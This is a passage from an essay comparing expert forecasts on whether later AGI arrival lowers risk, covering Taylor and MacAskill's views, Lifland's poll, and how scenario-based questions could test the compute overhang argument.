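Taylor and MacAskill doubt that later is better for almost the opposite reason to OpenAI's. They expect longer timelines to bring slower takeoff, and they weakly expect the wider spread of AI beforehand to be good. They also have little confidence in their estimates, and say they could easily have put the peak at the earliest date if they had made them on another day.

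None of these forecasts separates the possible causes of late arrival. When they thought about AGI after 2060, some respondents to Lifland's poll may have imagined a treaty, and others a sudden discovery in a forgotten field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is more promising because many of its questions have forecasters assume a specific scenario for AI progress, which helps isolate the extra risk from rapid near-term progress. To test the overhang argument, the scenarios would also have to specify why AGI was late, how much unused compute there was, and how many developers could use it.
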